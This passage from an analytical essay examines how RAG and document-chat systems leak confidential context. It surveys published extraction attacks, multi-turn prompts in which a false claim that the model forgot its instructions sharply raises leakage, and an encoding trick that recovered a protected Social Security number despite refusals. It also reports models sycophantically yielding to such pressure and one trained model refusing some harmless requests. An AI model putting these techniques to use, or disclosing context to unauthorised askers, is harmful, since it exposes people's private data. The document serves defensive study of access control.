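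To test whether the two parts work independently, Zhang and colleagues also combined every attack's topics with every attack's instruction, using the scientific collection and a small Qwen model. PoR's topics gave a coverage between 62.3% and 63.4% whichever instruction followed them, so the wording of the instruction hardly affected retrieval. The instruction did have a large effect on leakage. For topics from an attack called TGTB, leakage was 18.8% with that attack's own instruction and 35.7% with the one from Qi and colleagues, although coverage stayed at about 38%.

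Copying was less clearly independent of the topics used in the queries. TGTB's instruction triggered copying in 39.5% of queries with its own topics and in 77.0% with IKEA's. Some topics apparently make a model more likely to comply, or give it text that is easier to copy. Multiplying the two scores helps find the weak part of an attack, but it isn't an exact rule.

The leakage figures are shares of what 200 queries could have retrieved, not of the whole collection. The retriever's final selection was five chunks per query, so 200 queries could retrieve at most 1,000 emails. A score of 83.2% therefore means roughly 830 of the 577,401 emails, or 0.14% of the collection. Reaching most of a collection takes many more queries. In a longer run, apparently on the much smaller medical collection, PoR covered 30.4% after 500 queries, 47.0% after 1,000 and 83.7% after 6,000. By the end, another thousand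 queries added only 1.5 percentage points.

On the Enron emails with OpenAI's o4-mini, the researchers raised the threshold for counting a response as a leak from 0.3 to 0.9. PoR's measured leakage fell only from 74.8% to 68.6%, because the model usually copied the chunk nearly whole when it complied. TGTB's leakage fell by about half, from 24.8% to 12.0%, so weaker instructions can produce more partial copies.

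### Finding topics that reach new chunks

Unlike the colleague in the salary example, who knows what to ask about, an attacker who wants everything has to keep finding topics that lead to unseen chunks. The published methods differ most in how they do this. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compared six of them, giving all but IKEA the same instruction. Its retrieval score is the share of retrieved chunks that are new, which is much like coverage. The best method, DGEA, averaged 60.9%. It uses an embedding model to design queries far from everything already extracted. IKEA averaged 24.5%, and random text that a language model wrote from the same prompt each time averaged 11.7%.

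In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DGEA's coverage was only 5.1% to 17.1%, the lowest of the six attacks in nearly every case. The likely reason is a mismatch between embedding models. In the benchmark, DGEA did well when the attacker and the retriever used the same model, and its score dropped sharply when they didn't. Its queries are strings of tokens tuned to one model's vectors, and another model maps them to different places. Methods that write natural language, such as IKEA, worked about as well in both cases, so ordinary sentences are probably the better tool for an outsider who doesn't know which embedding model a company uses.

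IKEA did poorly in the same tests for a different reason. It is designed to work without a copying instruction, but Zhang and colleagues added one so that they could score it by the same measure. Its inventors did not intend it to be used this way, so its low leakage in those tests is weak evidence of how much an attacker could learn from paraphrased answers.

More varied queries raised the retrieval score of all six attacks. The benchmark's researchers modified the attacks so that each new query had to differ from the earlier queries and from the chunks already extracted, and IKEA's score rose from 24.5% to 35.5%. A lack of variety also limited the attack on EHRAgent's memory.

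Many systems include a rewriter, a component that rewords a user's question before the search to improve the results. This can unintentionally make topics easier for an attacker to find. When Zhang and colleagues added a rewriter, average coverage rose, and attacks with poorly designed topics improved, which made the results more even. The rewriter repaired the attacker's bad queries as it would a legitimate user's badly worded question.

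A long attack also costs money. The attacker often pays for a second language model to write the topics, and also pays for the replies if the target bills by usage. In a 200-query run on the scientific collection, Zhang and colleagues recorded about 584,000 output tokens for RAG-Thief and 15,000 for PoR, although PoR leaked more. *SNAPRAG* doesn't need the second model. It makes new queries by altering chunks it has already extracted, at several levels of detail, and queues each new chunk for the same treatment. The replies still cost roughly the same, because their length depends on how much text the target copies.

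Someone who wants a single document and can describe it needs none of this effort. The colleague needs one topic and one instruction, or just the instruction if the table is still in the context.

### Asking a second time

When a model ignores or refuses a request, a user can ask again. Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) tested this most directly in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*. They built a question-answering system and ran it on seven commercial models and three with open weights. Each prompt contained task instructions and two documents of about 100 words each, on news, finance, law or medicine. The attacker's first message asked an ordinary question about the subject, then asked the model to print the contents of the prompt. The second repeated the request, claiming that the model had forgotten to follow instructions.

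On average, the first message succeeded in 17.7% of attempts and the second in 86.2%. (Averaging the published figures for each model gives slightly higher rates of 18.6% and 87.6%.) GPT-4's success rate rose from 1.6% to 99.9%. Gemini Pro's rose least, from 28.7% to 43.2%, and it fell from 29.0% to 3.0% on medical questions, where the researchers noticed that Google's service was blocking their attempts.

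The second message contained no new topic and did not need one, because the documents were already in the prompt. The experiment is therefore a good model of the colleague who joins a thread while the salary table is still in the context.

To see which part of the second message was responsible, the team ran smaller tests with different combinations:

| First message | Second message | Average success of the second message |
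|---|---|---|
| Question only | Complaint only | 21.0% |
| Question only | Complaint and request | 57.5% |
| Question and request | Request only | 47.2% |
| Question and request | Complaint and request | 86.5% |

Repetition alone had a large effect. In the third row, the first message succeeded 17.3% of the time and a similar request in the next turn succeeded 47.2% of the time. Adding the complaint raised the figure by another 39 points. A false complaint also worked. In the second row, the attacker had asked only an ordinary question beforehand, so the model had forgotten nothing, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in when a user challenges them.

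The figure of 86.2% overstates how often documents leaked, because the study also counted a reply that gave away only the task instructions. The split for the main test was as follows:

| Content of the reply | Commercial, first message | Commercial, second message | Open, first message | Open, second message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and instructions | 5.3% | 67.9% | 2.6% | 63.5% |
| Documents only | 8.1% | 5.3% | 13.2% | 16.8% |
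| Instructions only | 5.1% | 11.4% | 3.0% | 14.0% |
| No leak | 81.5% | 15.3% | 81.2% | 5.7% |

The two rows that include documents add up to 13.4% for the commercial models after the first message and 73.2% after the second. For the open models, the totals are 15.8% and 80.3%. After the first message, both groups leaked documents more often than instructions, which is a problem for operators whose documents are more sensitive than their instructions.

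The leak measurement was less reliable for the first turn than for the second. Agarwal and colleagues counted a leak when ROUGE-L recall reached 0.90, and they checked this test against their own reading of 100 replies per turn. It caught every real leak, but only 64% of the first-turn leaks it flagged were real, compared with 96% in the second turn. A test that misses no leaks but raises false alarms overestimates leakage, so the true first-turn rate was probably below 17.7% and the increase between turns larger than reported. The paper instead concludes that the test probably underestimates leakage.

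All ten models are now obsolete. The team ran the OpenAI models in March 2024, and the rest of the list includes Claude 1.3, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, so 86.2% is not a usable estimate for a current product. But it may well still be true that testers can infer little from one refused request about what the next message will obtain.

In their 200-query attacks on newer models, Zhang and colleagues varied the topic but kept the instruction the same, so they did not test whether pressing a model after it refuses still works.

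Other recent multi-turn tests looked at different kinds of harm. *APort Vault* (2026) tested agents that make payments and counted transfers that the rules did not permit. Forged receipts produced such transfers in 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts at the middle difficulty levels. Claims of authority produced only a small increase, from 5 in 18,885 to 13 in 17,666, and results for other methods barely changed. One cluster of similar attacks accounted for almost the whole increase. Agarwal and colleagues likewise tested one script, in several paraphrases, so their result may not extend to other ways of continuing a conversation.

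### Long conversations and training data

Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, studied ten-turn conversations with RAG systems, but they were looking for text the models had memorised in training rather than retrieved documents. They used three older models, GPT-J-6B and two sizes of Pythia, whose public training data includes Enron emails. The retriever's documents were Wikipedia passages that contained none of the Enron addresses or phone numbers the researchers sought.

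They counted a contact detail as leaked only if it did not appear in anything the model received on that turn. In the main experiment, this rule removed between 29% and 53% of the matches, depending on the model. Nearly all the removed matches were addresses that the attacker had typed in at the start and the model had repeated. A study of conversational extraction would instead count only text that came from the context and that the asker had no right to.

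With retrieval on, keeping the full conversation history led to 3.6 to 4.9 times as many leaked details as clearing the history before each turn. The numbers were small. GPT-J-6B leaked an average of 0.13 details per conversation when the history was cleared and 0.64 when it was kept. Keeping just one earlier turn led to about as much leakage as keeping the full history. Replacing the retrieved passages with random Wikipedia passages gave a similar ratio, so the effect did not depend on what the retriever found.

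These results are not evidence that a salary table in the context leaks more easily in a long conversation, because the models had no chat training and the attacker mostly gave them phrases to continue. They still give privacy testers a reason to test whole conversations and record how much history the application keeps. Khaderi and colleagues also describe a closer parallel to the salary table case, a framework by Das and colleagues for repeatedly questioning an agent about sensitive information it can access. Its use revealed leaks that defences designed for single messages had missed.

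Khaderi and colleagues chose the Enron emails because models had trained on them, and newer models may have too. When Zhang and colleagues used the emails as the document collection, models may therefore have copied some of them more easily than they would copy a company's unpublished emails. PoR triggered GPT-5.1 at a similar rate on the financial collection (98.5%), but those documents are also public.

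## Why the model complies

When the colleague asks for the salary table, the model only continues the sequence it has received, without checking whether the colleague is allowed to see the table. That sequence contains the system prompt, the table, the manager's earlier questions and the colleague's request, all of which can influence any token of the reply.

### Labels for sources but not for readers

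The sequence has some structure. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) lists four types of message separated by special tokens: the operator's system messages, users' messages, the model's own replies, and the output of tools such as web search.

These markers show what kind of source a passage came from, but not who may read it. In the team's thread, the manager and the colleague are both users, so the same marker introduces their questions about pay. The operator could say in the system prompt that only the manager may see the table, but the model would then have to work out who was asking, often only from what that person had typed.

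Text from a memory store has the same problem. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to limit over-sharing assumed the model would receive memories as a flat list of text and would have to infer which ones suit the occasion.

Document chat requires a model that can copy from its context. To answer the question about ACME's cash flow, the model has to reproduce a figure that may appear only in the retrieved documents. It uses the same ability to give the manager one salary as to give the colleague the whole table, and the two differ only in how much it copies.

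Copying also tends to continue once it has started, because each copied word joins the sequence and makes the next word of the source more likely. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that models which complied usually copied a chunk nearly whole. It also fits the observation by Qi and colleagues that when a chunk broke off mid-sentence, the models tended to make up a continuation instead of moving on to the next chunk. An attacker would then receive invented text joined to the real passage.

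### What instruction tuning changes

The copying seems to come largely from instruction tuning, not just from a model's tendency to continue text. Qi and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models, two sizes of Llama 2 and two models from Mistral. A base model has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Instruction tuning raised the overlap between the reply and the retrieved text by 65.76 ROUGE points on average. The tuned versions averaged about 81 in the main experiment, so the base versions apparently scored only about 15.

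This comparison is the best evidence that models comply because they were trained to follow instructions, since the two versions of each model share a design and most of their training. A base model can very probably copy, but it treats an order to copy as text to continue, and may continue it with another order or something unrelated. Tuning trains it to do what a request asks. All four models are old, and the comparison can't show which part of the tuning matters, because tuning also changes the format and length of replies.

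### Where the request comes in the sequence

The position of the request also affected how much a model copied. Qi and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with the request placed before or after the retrieved text. The model copied more when the request came first than when it came last and the model had to go back to the beginning of the text. Longer chunks increased the difference. The researchers then inserted the request at each of the 15 gaps between 16 chunks. The model copied most when the request was near either end and least when it was somewhat past the middle.

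They suggest that the model's position encoding favours recent text, while its left-to-right processing gives early text more chances to influence what follows, but they did not test these two causes separately. They also acknowledge that current RAG systems don't put users' messages between chunks. The experiment didn't measure the effect of a growing distance between an old table and a new request at the end, which would be the relevant change in the team's thread.

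Qi and colleagues also tested the effect of position using PINE, a technique that makes a model treat the texts within a group equally, whatever their order. They put the documents and the user's message in one group and left the system prompt outside it. The ROUGE-L score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fell from 91.29 to 71.29, so position seems to matter, but most of the copying remained. PINE also separated the system prompt from everything else, which may account for some of the drop. The comparison covers only leakage, so it doesn't show whether ordinary answers also got worse.

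### Obedient models and faithful answers

If instruction tuning makes models leak, models that follow instructions better should leak more. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's leak rate with its score on IFEval, which tests how reliably a model carries out explicit instructions. The correlation was 0.578, with a p-value of 0.039.

The correlation is weak support. Squaring it gives 0.33, so differences in IFEval scores account for about a third of the variation in leakage. The two published figures together imply a sample of 13 models, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of about 0.04 to 0.86, so the true relationship could be very strong or almost absent. The models also aren't independent of one another, since seven of the 15 whose scores the paper lists come from the Qwen family. The scores look noisy too, since a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored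 89.83 while one with 72 billion scored 83.73. Models that follow instructions well are also often newer and better at using long contexts, and either of these could increase copying.

The results for the six models in the main comparison show how much the pattern depends on a single model. The averages below cover all 24 combinations of six attacks and four collections:

| Model | IFEval score | Average trigger rate | Lowest | Highest |
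|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 78.4% | 31.0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 91.5 | 65.7% | 11.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 86.5 | 74.7% | 14.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.3 | 71.6% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 85.2 | 62.6% | 0.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.2 | 53.6% | 0.2% | 100% |

Across these six, the correlation between the IFEval score and the average is 0.78. Without DeepSeek-V3 it drops to 0.38.

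DeepSeek-V3 has the lowest IFEval score and the lowest average, as the theory predicts, but RAG-Thief's instruction still made it copy text in at least 97% of queries on every collection. TGTB's instruction never got above 14%. PoR's rarely worked on the Enron emails but succeeded in 89.7% of queries on the financial documents. The theory also doesn't explain why RAG-Thief's instruction almost never worked on GPT-5.1 with the emails but worked on Qwen-3-8B in 97.5% of queries, since the two models have almost identical IFEval scores. A model's general obedience may raise its average, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular request will succeed.

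Zhang and colleagues also found that leakage rose with faithfulness, a judging model's rating of how closely an answer keeps to the retrieved text. They tested six models on three collections, using several versions of the pipeline. A link is unsurprising, since a faithful answer draws on the documents and a leak reproduces them. But some of it may come from differences between the pipelines. In one version, a summariser rewrote the chunks before the model received them, which lowered both faithfulness and leakage. The model could hardly copy wording it never received, so that result doesn't show that training a model to be more faithful would make it leak more.

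### Training models to rank instructions

If training made models comply, better training might make them refuse. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made the best-known attempt at this in 2024. They argued that models were giving a user's text the same priority as the operator's, and they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions in system messages above those in users' messages, and both above those in third-party content such as search results.

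The researchers trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that agreed with higher-ranked ones. To do this, they split compound requests, such as one for a poem of a certain length in a certain language, across different ranks and trained the model to give the same answer it would have given to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed.

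"The Instruction Hierarchy" treats requests for the system message as conflicting instructions. The trained model was supposed to refuse to repeat the message but still answer simple questions about it, such as whether it had a web browser. Defence against system message extraction improved by 63%. Robustness to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused some harmless requests.

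So training can change what a model discloses. But the system message is easy to protect because it always has the same label and the model can learn one rule for all of it, whereas documents vary. In an application that delivers documents as tool output, they have the lowest rank, which means the model should ignore any orders written in them. That rank doesn't require the model to keep their contents from the user. The colleague's request to quote the table is a user's instruction, and it conflicts with nothing ranked above it unless the system prompt restricts quoting. A model that has learned the hierarchy perfectly could therefore quote the table.

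If the system prompt contains a rule against quoting salaries, ranking the system prompt above user messages should help the model keep to that rule when the colleague objects. The rule still has to identify which text is confidential and who may see it, because training on the hierarchy teaches the model to obey the operator but not to recognise what the operator would want to protect.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ranks instructions on five levels, where earlier published methods stopped at three or four, and gives violations near the top more weight in training. It uses "no write up", a computer security term for stopping low-ranked sources from altering high-ranked material, to describe the rule that tool output must not override the platform's safety rules. Security engineers have a separate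 rule for secrecy, "no read up", which stops a low-ranked person from reading high-ranked material. Ranking instructions enforces only the first rule, so it does not address conversational extraction, which breaks the second.

Ranking also makes the labels more important. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that model providers deliberately train for the hierarchy, and that ordinary training data reinforces it because the assistant nearly always follows the system prompt in logged conversations. As a result, the model gives text more influence when it has a privileged label. The paper cites an attack that forges role markers inside tool output to gain that influence, and concludes that correct labelling is a security requirement.

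### Keeping a stated secret

Recent models are good at refusing direct requests for information that an operator has explicitly identified as secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, by giving them a random number and telling them never to reveal it. None of the 160 direct requests obtained the number. If each model received an equal share, that was only 20 requests, and 20 refusals are compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 14%.

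They tested two of the models more heavily, as personal assistants whose files included a US Social Security number. Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed it in 350 direct requests each, with contexts of up to 256,000 tokens. The models Agarwal and colleagues tested in 2024 did much worse at protecting documents. But a Social Security number is unusually easy to recognise as secret, while a clause in a draft contract may look no different from the public text around it.

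Claude and Gemini refused every direct request for the number, but an indirect request often worked. The researchers had another model optimise a prompt that told the assistant to encode the digits in a feature of its reply. This recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude and 29 of 70 with Gemini. In 69 of its 70 trials, Claude also wrote out the number in plain text while working on the encoding. The refusals evidently depended on the form of the request, not only on the number's sensitivity.

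The same paper found that a secret can affect replies even when nobody asks for it in any form. The researchers gave models harmless tasks, such as listing random numbers, and trained a separate program to guess the secret from the answers. They suspect that this works because a model with orders to protect a number tends to leave it out of its lists. They call this suppression and measure it, for a secret of *N* digits, as

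$$\text{suppression}=1-\frac{P(\text{secret})}{10^{-N}}$$

where *P*(secret) is how often the protected number turns up among the *N*-digit numbers that the model produces. A score of 1 means that it never appears, and 0 means that it appears as often as chance would predict.

At best, the program recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude and 44% from Gemini. It did no better than chance at four digits with GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, which suppressed the secret less. Across all eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also tended to leak it more (rank correlation 0.95), although most of this correlation came from the gap between models that leaked a lot and models that hardly leaked.

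This would be a poor way to steal a salary table, because the attacker has to know the length of the secret and train the program on many replies from the same model. The researchers also didn't test it on free text. The result still supports the single-sequence account, because the secret changed the models' replies even when they refused to state it. When the context held several numbers, the program could recover only the protected one. So the models treated the confidential value differently from the other numbers, but only after an instruction had identified it.

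### Leaks without an attacker

A model may also disclose text that nobody tried to obtain. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with assistants that write messages on a user's behalf. The benchmark is based on contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether sharing information suits the social setting. For example, a blood pressure reading belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a landlord.

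The researchers generated ten fictional people with an average of 147 facts each, on subjects such as health, money and legal trouble. The model received all of a person's facts as a list of memories, along with a task such as applying for a bank loan. Each person had about 46 tasks. On average, a task required about seven of the facts, and about 84 were inappropriate for it. The rest were debatable, and the researchers left them out of the scores.

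They scored two things. Completeness is the share of the necessary facts that the model included. The violation score counts facts that appeared where they shouldn't:

$$\text{Violation@}n=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\;\max_{t\in T_a,\;i\le n}R(y_{t,i},a)$$

*A* is the set of facts that should stay out of at least one task, and *T_a* is the set of tasks that fact *a* should stay out of. The model writes *n* messages for each task, and *y_{t,i}* is the *i*-th message for task *t*. *R* is 1 if that message states the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A fact counts as leaked if even one message states it in a task it should stay out of.

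GPT-5's violation score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, with one message per task. With five messages per task, it reached 25.1%. The same prompt exposed different facts each time, but some facts seem to have leaked repeatedly while others were fairly safe. Mireshghallah and colleagues are therefore only partly right to call this behaviour arbitrary and unstable. If every fact had had the same 9.6% chance of leaking in each round of 40 tasks, five rounds would have exposed 39.6% of them, not 25.1%.

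Violation scores varied among the other models, but none combined a low score with high completeness. GPT-4o had the lowest violation score, 14.8%, but also the lowest completeness, 43.9%. Qwen-3 32B scored 69.1% for violations and 57.6% for completeness. GPT-5 included 56.6% of the necessary facts, and its mistakes often involved facts from the relevant general area. When it wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the financial facts it needed and leaked 14.3% of those it should have withheld.

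GPT-5 also supplied the labels. The researchers asked it to judge each fact from the viewpoints of three types of people, ranging from very private to unconcerned about privacy, and kept only the labels on which all its answers agreed. So GPT-5 could judge a fact inappropriate when asked and still include it when writing the message. It failed on these facts because it didn't apply that judgment while writing.

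The researchers tried three ways of telling GPT-5 to be careful. The stricter wordings reduced violations but also made the model leave out facts that the task required. Larger Qwen models had fewer violations and gave more complete answers, but only up to a certain size. Letting a Qwen model reason before answering was more promising, since it reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness.

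The scores probably understate how much irrelevant memories affect a reply, because the judging model counted a fact only if the message stated it in full. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from Claude Opus 4.6's messages whether a given memory was in the context. Its true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a judge that looked only for explicit statements. Fairoze and colleagues used only one profile, and detecting that a memory was present is less serious than reading it.

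Training aimed directly at disclosure seems to work better than prompting. Schneier's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* reproduces the abstract of a paper whose method substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure through reinforcement learning on only 700 synthetic examples. *It Takes Two* (2026) compared a newer method with CI-RL, which appears to be the method in that abstract, on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. After 48 CIMemories tasks, the violation score was about 26% for the untrained model, 21% with CI-RL and under 5% with the newer method. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier paper's results, and a model can also score low on violations by sharing too little. Still, the drop to under 5% is strong evidence that models can learn discretion.

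*Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning to make a model more helpful can lead it to volunteer details from memory, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An operator who fine-tunes a discreet model on ordinary customer conversations may therefore make it less discreet.

Every CIMemories task also names the recipient, which document chat often doesn't do, so a model can learn that a landlord shouldn't receive medical details. In the team's thread, the manager and the colleague have the same label, so even a model with excellent judgement about who should see salaries couldn't tell from the label which of them was asking.

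## What each part of the pipeline takes on trust

If the label on a message doesn't identify which user is asking, some other part of the system has to keep the salary table from the colleague. In a plain pipeline, no part does. Each step is safe only under a condition that it doesn't check. These conditions are easy to miss because the table can leak even when every step works as its developers intended.

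### From the folder to the reply

Suppose the table starts as a file in a company folder, and only the manager and two directors can open it. The file system stores the list of these three readers separately from the file's text. An indexing program opens the file through a service account, an account for software that can often read every folder. The program cuts the text into fourteen chunks and saves them with their vectors, but it doesn't save the list of readers unless a developer has told it to. Without that list, the index is safe only if everyone who can ask a question is allowed to see every chunk in it.

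Arcjet's *How to prevent LLMs surfacing confidential employee or customer data*, a vendor's guide, describes a search that returns a forbidden chunk "because the index was built without permissions". This can happen without anyone injecting anything, so Arcjet considers the user's message the wrong place to look. A colleague's question about pay may be worded like anyone else's.

The retriever depends on the same condition. It sorts chunks by their similarity to the question, so it ranks the table first if the table answers the question best. A more accurate retriever therefore makes this leak more likely.

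Next, the prompt builder (the code that assembles the context) joins the chunks to the user's message. This is safe only if it is acceptable to combine any text the retriever can return with any message. Even if the index records who may read each chunk, the prompt builder normally copies only the text, so nothing in the merged text shows that only three people may read the salaries.

A developer could write the restriction into the prompt, but the model would receive it as more text. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that suggests how badly this can work. It tested Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers from a company's own files, by planting a false sales report with a notice that its contents were confidential. Copilot then refused to answer a question about those sales, so the notice in the false report blocked the use of a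 genuine report on the same subject that the person asking was allowed to read. Anyone who can save a file can write such a notice, but changing a file's real permissions requires the right to do so.

Merging also raises the question of who may read the reply. Let *A(x)* be the set of people who may read an item *x*. If the context contains items *x₁* to *xₘ*, the reply could draw on any of them, so the only people who can safely receive it are those with access to all of them:

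$$A(\text{reply})=A(x_1)\cap A(x_2)\cap\dots\cap A(x_m)$$

Suppose the context holds a staff handbook open to all 200 employees, the salary table, and a draft contract that the manager and two lawyers may read. Only the manager may read all three. Under this rule, a reply about holiday entitlement could go only to the manager, even though the handbook alone answers the question. The rule has to be this strict because the application can't determine which items influenced the reply.

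Security engineers call the tracking of such restrictions information flow control. RoyChowdhury and colleagues write that the work of managing labels has kept it out of practical use in ordinary systems, and that as of 2024 no one had implemented it inside language models. A typical document chat doesn't track these restrictions and sends the reply to whoever asked.

The application then carries the turn forward in the session's history, which is safe only if everyone in the session has the same rights. In the team's thread, the manager was allowed to load the table at turn 1, so a check then would have passed. When the colleague joins at turn 5, a check that runs only during retrieval will miss the change, because the application resends the old turn without retrieving anything. A finding from August 2026 concerns a related weakness. Clients received hidden reasoning, the working that a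 model produces before its answer, in a form that other sessions accepted.

The output step sends the reply to the user. Without a filter, this step is safe only if the model has withheld whatever the user shouldn't see. Copilot had a compliance check at this point, but according to RoyChowdhury and colleagues it did not check whether the information came from a deleted document. A filter may easily recognise a salary, but to decide whether the user may see it, the filter would need the user's identity and the table's list of permitted readers. That list stayed in the folder when the indexing program copied the text.

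Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey of 152 papers, warn that a compromise at any one stage can bring down the whole system's security perimeter. That may be fair for the full range of attacks they cover, but for this leak the stages are not equally important. Let *E* mean that forbidden text enters the context, *D* that the model discloses it and *M* that the output filter misses it. The chance that a request succeeds is

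$$P(\text{leak})=P(E)\times P(D\mid E)\times P(M\mid D,E)$$

If the text is always in the context, the model complies with 70% of requests, and the filter misses 20% of the resulting leaks, then 14% of requests succeed. If the text never enters the context, no requests succeed, regardless of how often the model complies or how many leaks the filter misses. To control what enters the context, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises that a model with access to documents should be able to reach only what the user is allowed to see. Arcjet likewise applies the check to the search and its results, before the results become context.

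### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy used the term in a 1988 paper, where his example was a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared computer. The compiler could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where it saved their debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing records.

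The compiler in Hardy's story had both its own authority and the user's, and it did not track which one it was using for each file. A document chat that searches through a service account has the same fault. When a colleague who can't open the salary table asks the chat about salaries, the chat reads the table with the service account's rights and returns the answer. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe someone without permission tricking the deputy into acting for them, but the colleague may not need a trick. Hardy's user had to know the name of the billing file, while the colleague only has to mention pay for the retriever to find the table.

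Hardy also suggested capabilities as a remedy. A capability is a token that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which the user didn't have. The nearest equivalent in document chat is to search with the asker's credentials instead of the service account's.

The essay *"Disregard that!" attacks* reaches a similar idea while addressing a different problem. It argues that nobody should share a context with people they don't trust, mainly because an untrusted person can take over what the model does. A closing note suggests that users could log in to an ordinary API and connect their own model to it. The model would then have no more access than its user, so a user who manipulated it could obtain only what they already had access to.

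Searching with the asker's credentials limits what the search returns, but not what the application reveals from the team's thread. At turn 1, the application properly used the manager's credentials to fetch the table. By turn 5, it is relying on the manager's access to share that table with the colleague, and there is no new search in which to apply the colleague's credentials.

### Copilot and its out-of-date index

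ConfusedPilot takes its name from Hardy's confused deputy, but its attacker's position differs from the colleague's. The team, mostly from the University of Texas at Austin, assumed a dishonest employee who could save a document on a shared drive and wanted to mislead or expose others through Copilot's answers. They explicitly excluded attacks that manipulate Copilot through typed prompts, so most of their results concern planted documents and false answers, not conversational extraction.

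Their work on deleted files is more relevant. Copilot did not search the documents themselves. It searched an index that it refreshed from time to time, so a deleted document could still supply answers. The researchers kept the files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage system, and sent Copilot the same query over and over after a deletion, recording when the answer changed:

| What the researchers deleted | Still in text replies for | Still in newly generated documents for |
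|---|---|---|
| False text, from a planted document | 74.4 seconds | 38.8 seconds |
| A whole planted document | 42.4 seconds | Copilot generated none |
| Genuine text, from a document that remained | 183.4 seconds | 143.2 seconds |
| A whole genuine document | 164.2 seconds | Copilot generated none |

An attacker would need luck or inside knowledge to ask within the three-minute window, but the researchers describe a case in which it could matter. An owner shares a confidential file with the wrong person and withdraws access before that person opens it. Normally nothing would have leaked, but if Copilot indexed the file in the meantime, the person may be able to get its contents by asking for them.

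The preprint gives good evidence that the index lagged behind the files. It is reasonable to infer that the same lag exposed files to people who had lost access, but the timings do not quite establish this. They measure how long deleted text survived, not how long withdrawn permissions stayed in effect, and a system might update permissions faster or slower than text. The preprint is also rough (the heading of its section on stale data still carries a note that it needs rewriting).

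For more than two minutes after the text was removed, Copilot could also use it to write a new document. That document could remain indefinitely after the index caught up, and it would have its own owner and list of readers, which could differ from the original's.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues gave three causes: the model cannot enforce the security requirements of each piece of data, instructions and data reach it in one string, and the vendor had accepted a less current index in exchange for speed. Only the last depends on how a company runs its index. An operator could shorten the lag by updating the index more often, but replies would be slower and require more computing. The researchers thought the lag tolerable for public or barely confidential documents.

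All these timings date from 2024 and may no longer describe Copilot. Since then, a paper on Microsoft's own research site has taken up the other gap, several people using one assistant. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, warn that companies increasingly deploy models that interact with multiple users, that fine-tuning such models on internal data can leak it to people without the right to see it, and that adding RAG makes the risks worse. The demand in their title can be put as a condition. If *P* is the set of people in a session, an item *x* may be in the context only if

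$$P\subseteq A(x)$$

that is, only if every participant may read it. The salary table meets the condition while the manager is alone in the thread and fails it once the colleague joins. The application would then have to remove the table, and any reply that quoted it, or start the colleague in a new session. Fine-tuning is harder to deal with, because a model's weights contain no separate item to remove when the participants change.

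### How a database handles the same request

Suppose the company instead keeps its salaries in a database, with a rule that only the manager and the two directors may read the rows. The manager and the colleague log in under their own names and send the same query. The manager gets the salaries, and the colleague gets an empty result or an error, because the database checks the name on the connection against the rule before it answers any query. The colleague can't change the result by rephrasing the query, repeating it or claiming to be the manager in a comment, because the rule doesn't depend on what the colleague writes.

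If the company revokes a director's access at noon, that director's next query fails. But text that entered the context of the team's thread at turn 1 stays there until the application removes it, even if anyone's permissions change.

Databases do not solve the problem by themselves, though. Many web applications connect to their database through a single account for all users, so the database checks only the application's broad rights, and the application becomes the deputy. Its developers have to write the per-user checks themselves, and a forgotten check exposes other people's records. A database can enforce a rule that doesn't depend on how a request is worded, but somebody has to write the rule and pass on the asker's identity. An index of chunks can do the same with a permission filter.

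A database doesn't protect rows after it returns them. A manager with access to salaries can export them to a spreadsheet and email it to the whole company. A chat's context is a similar copy, since the database's access rule no longer applies to it. But the manager chooses whom to email, whereas an application can show the copy to a colleague without access even if nobody decided to share it.

### Treating the context as readable

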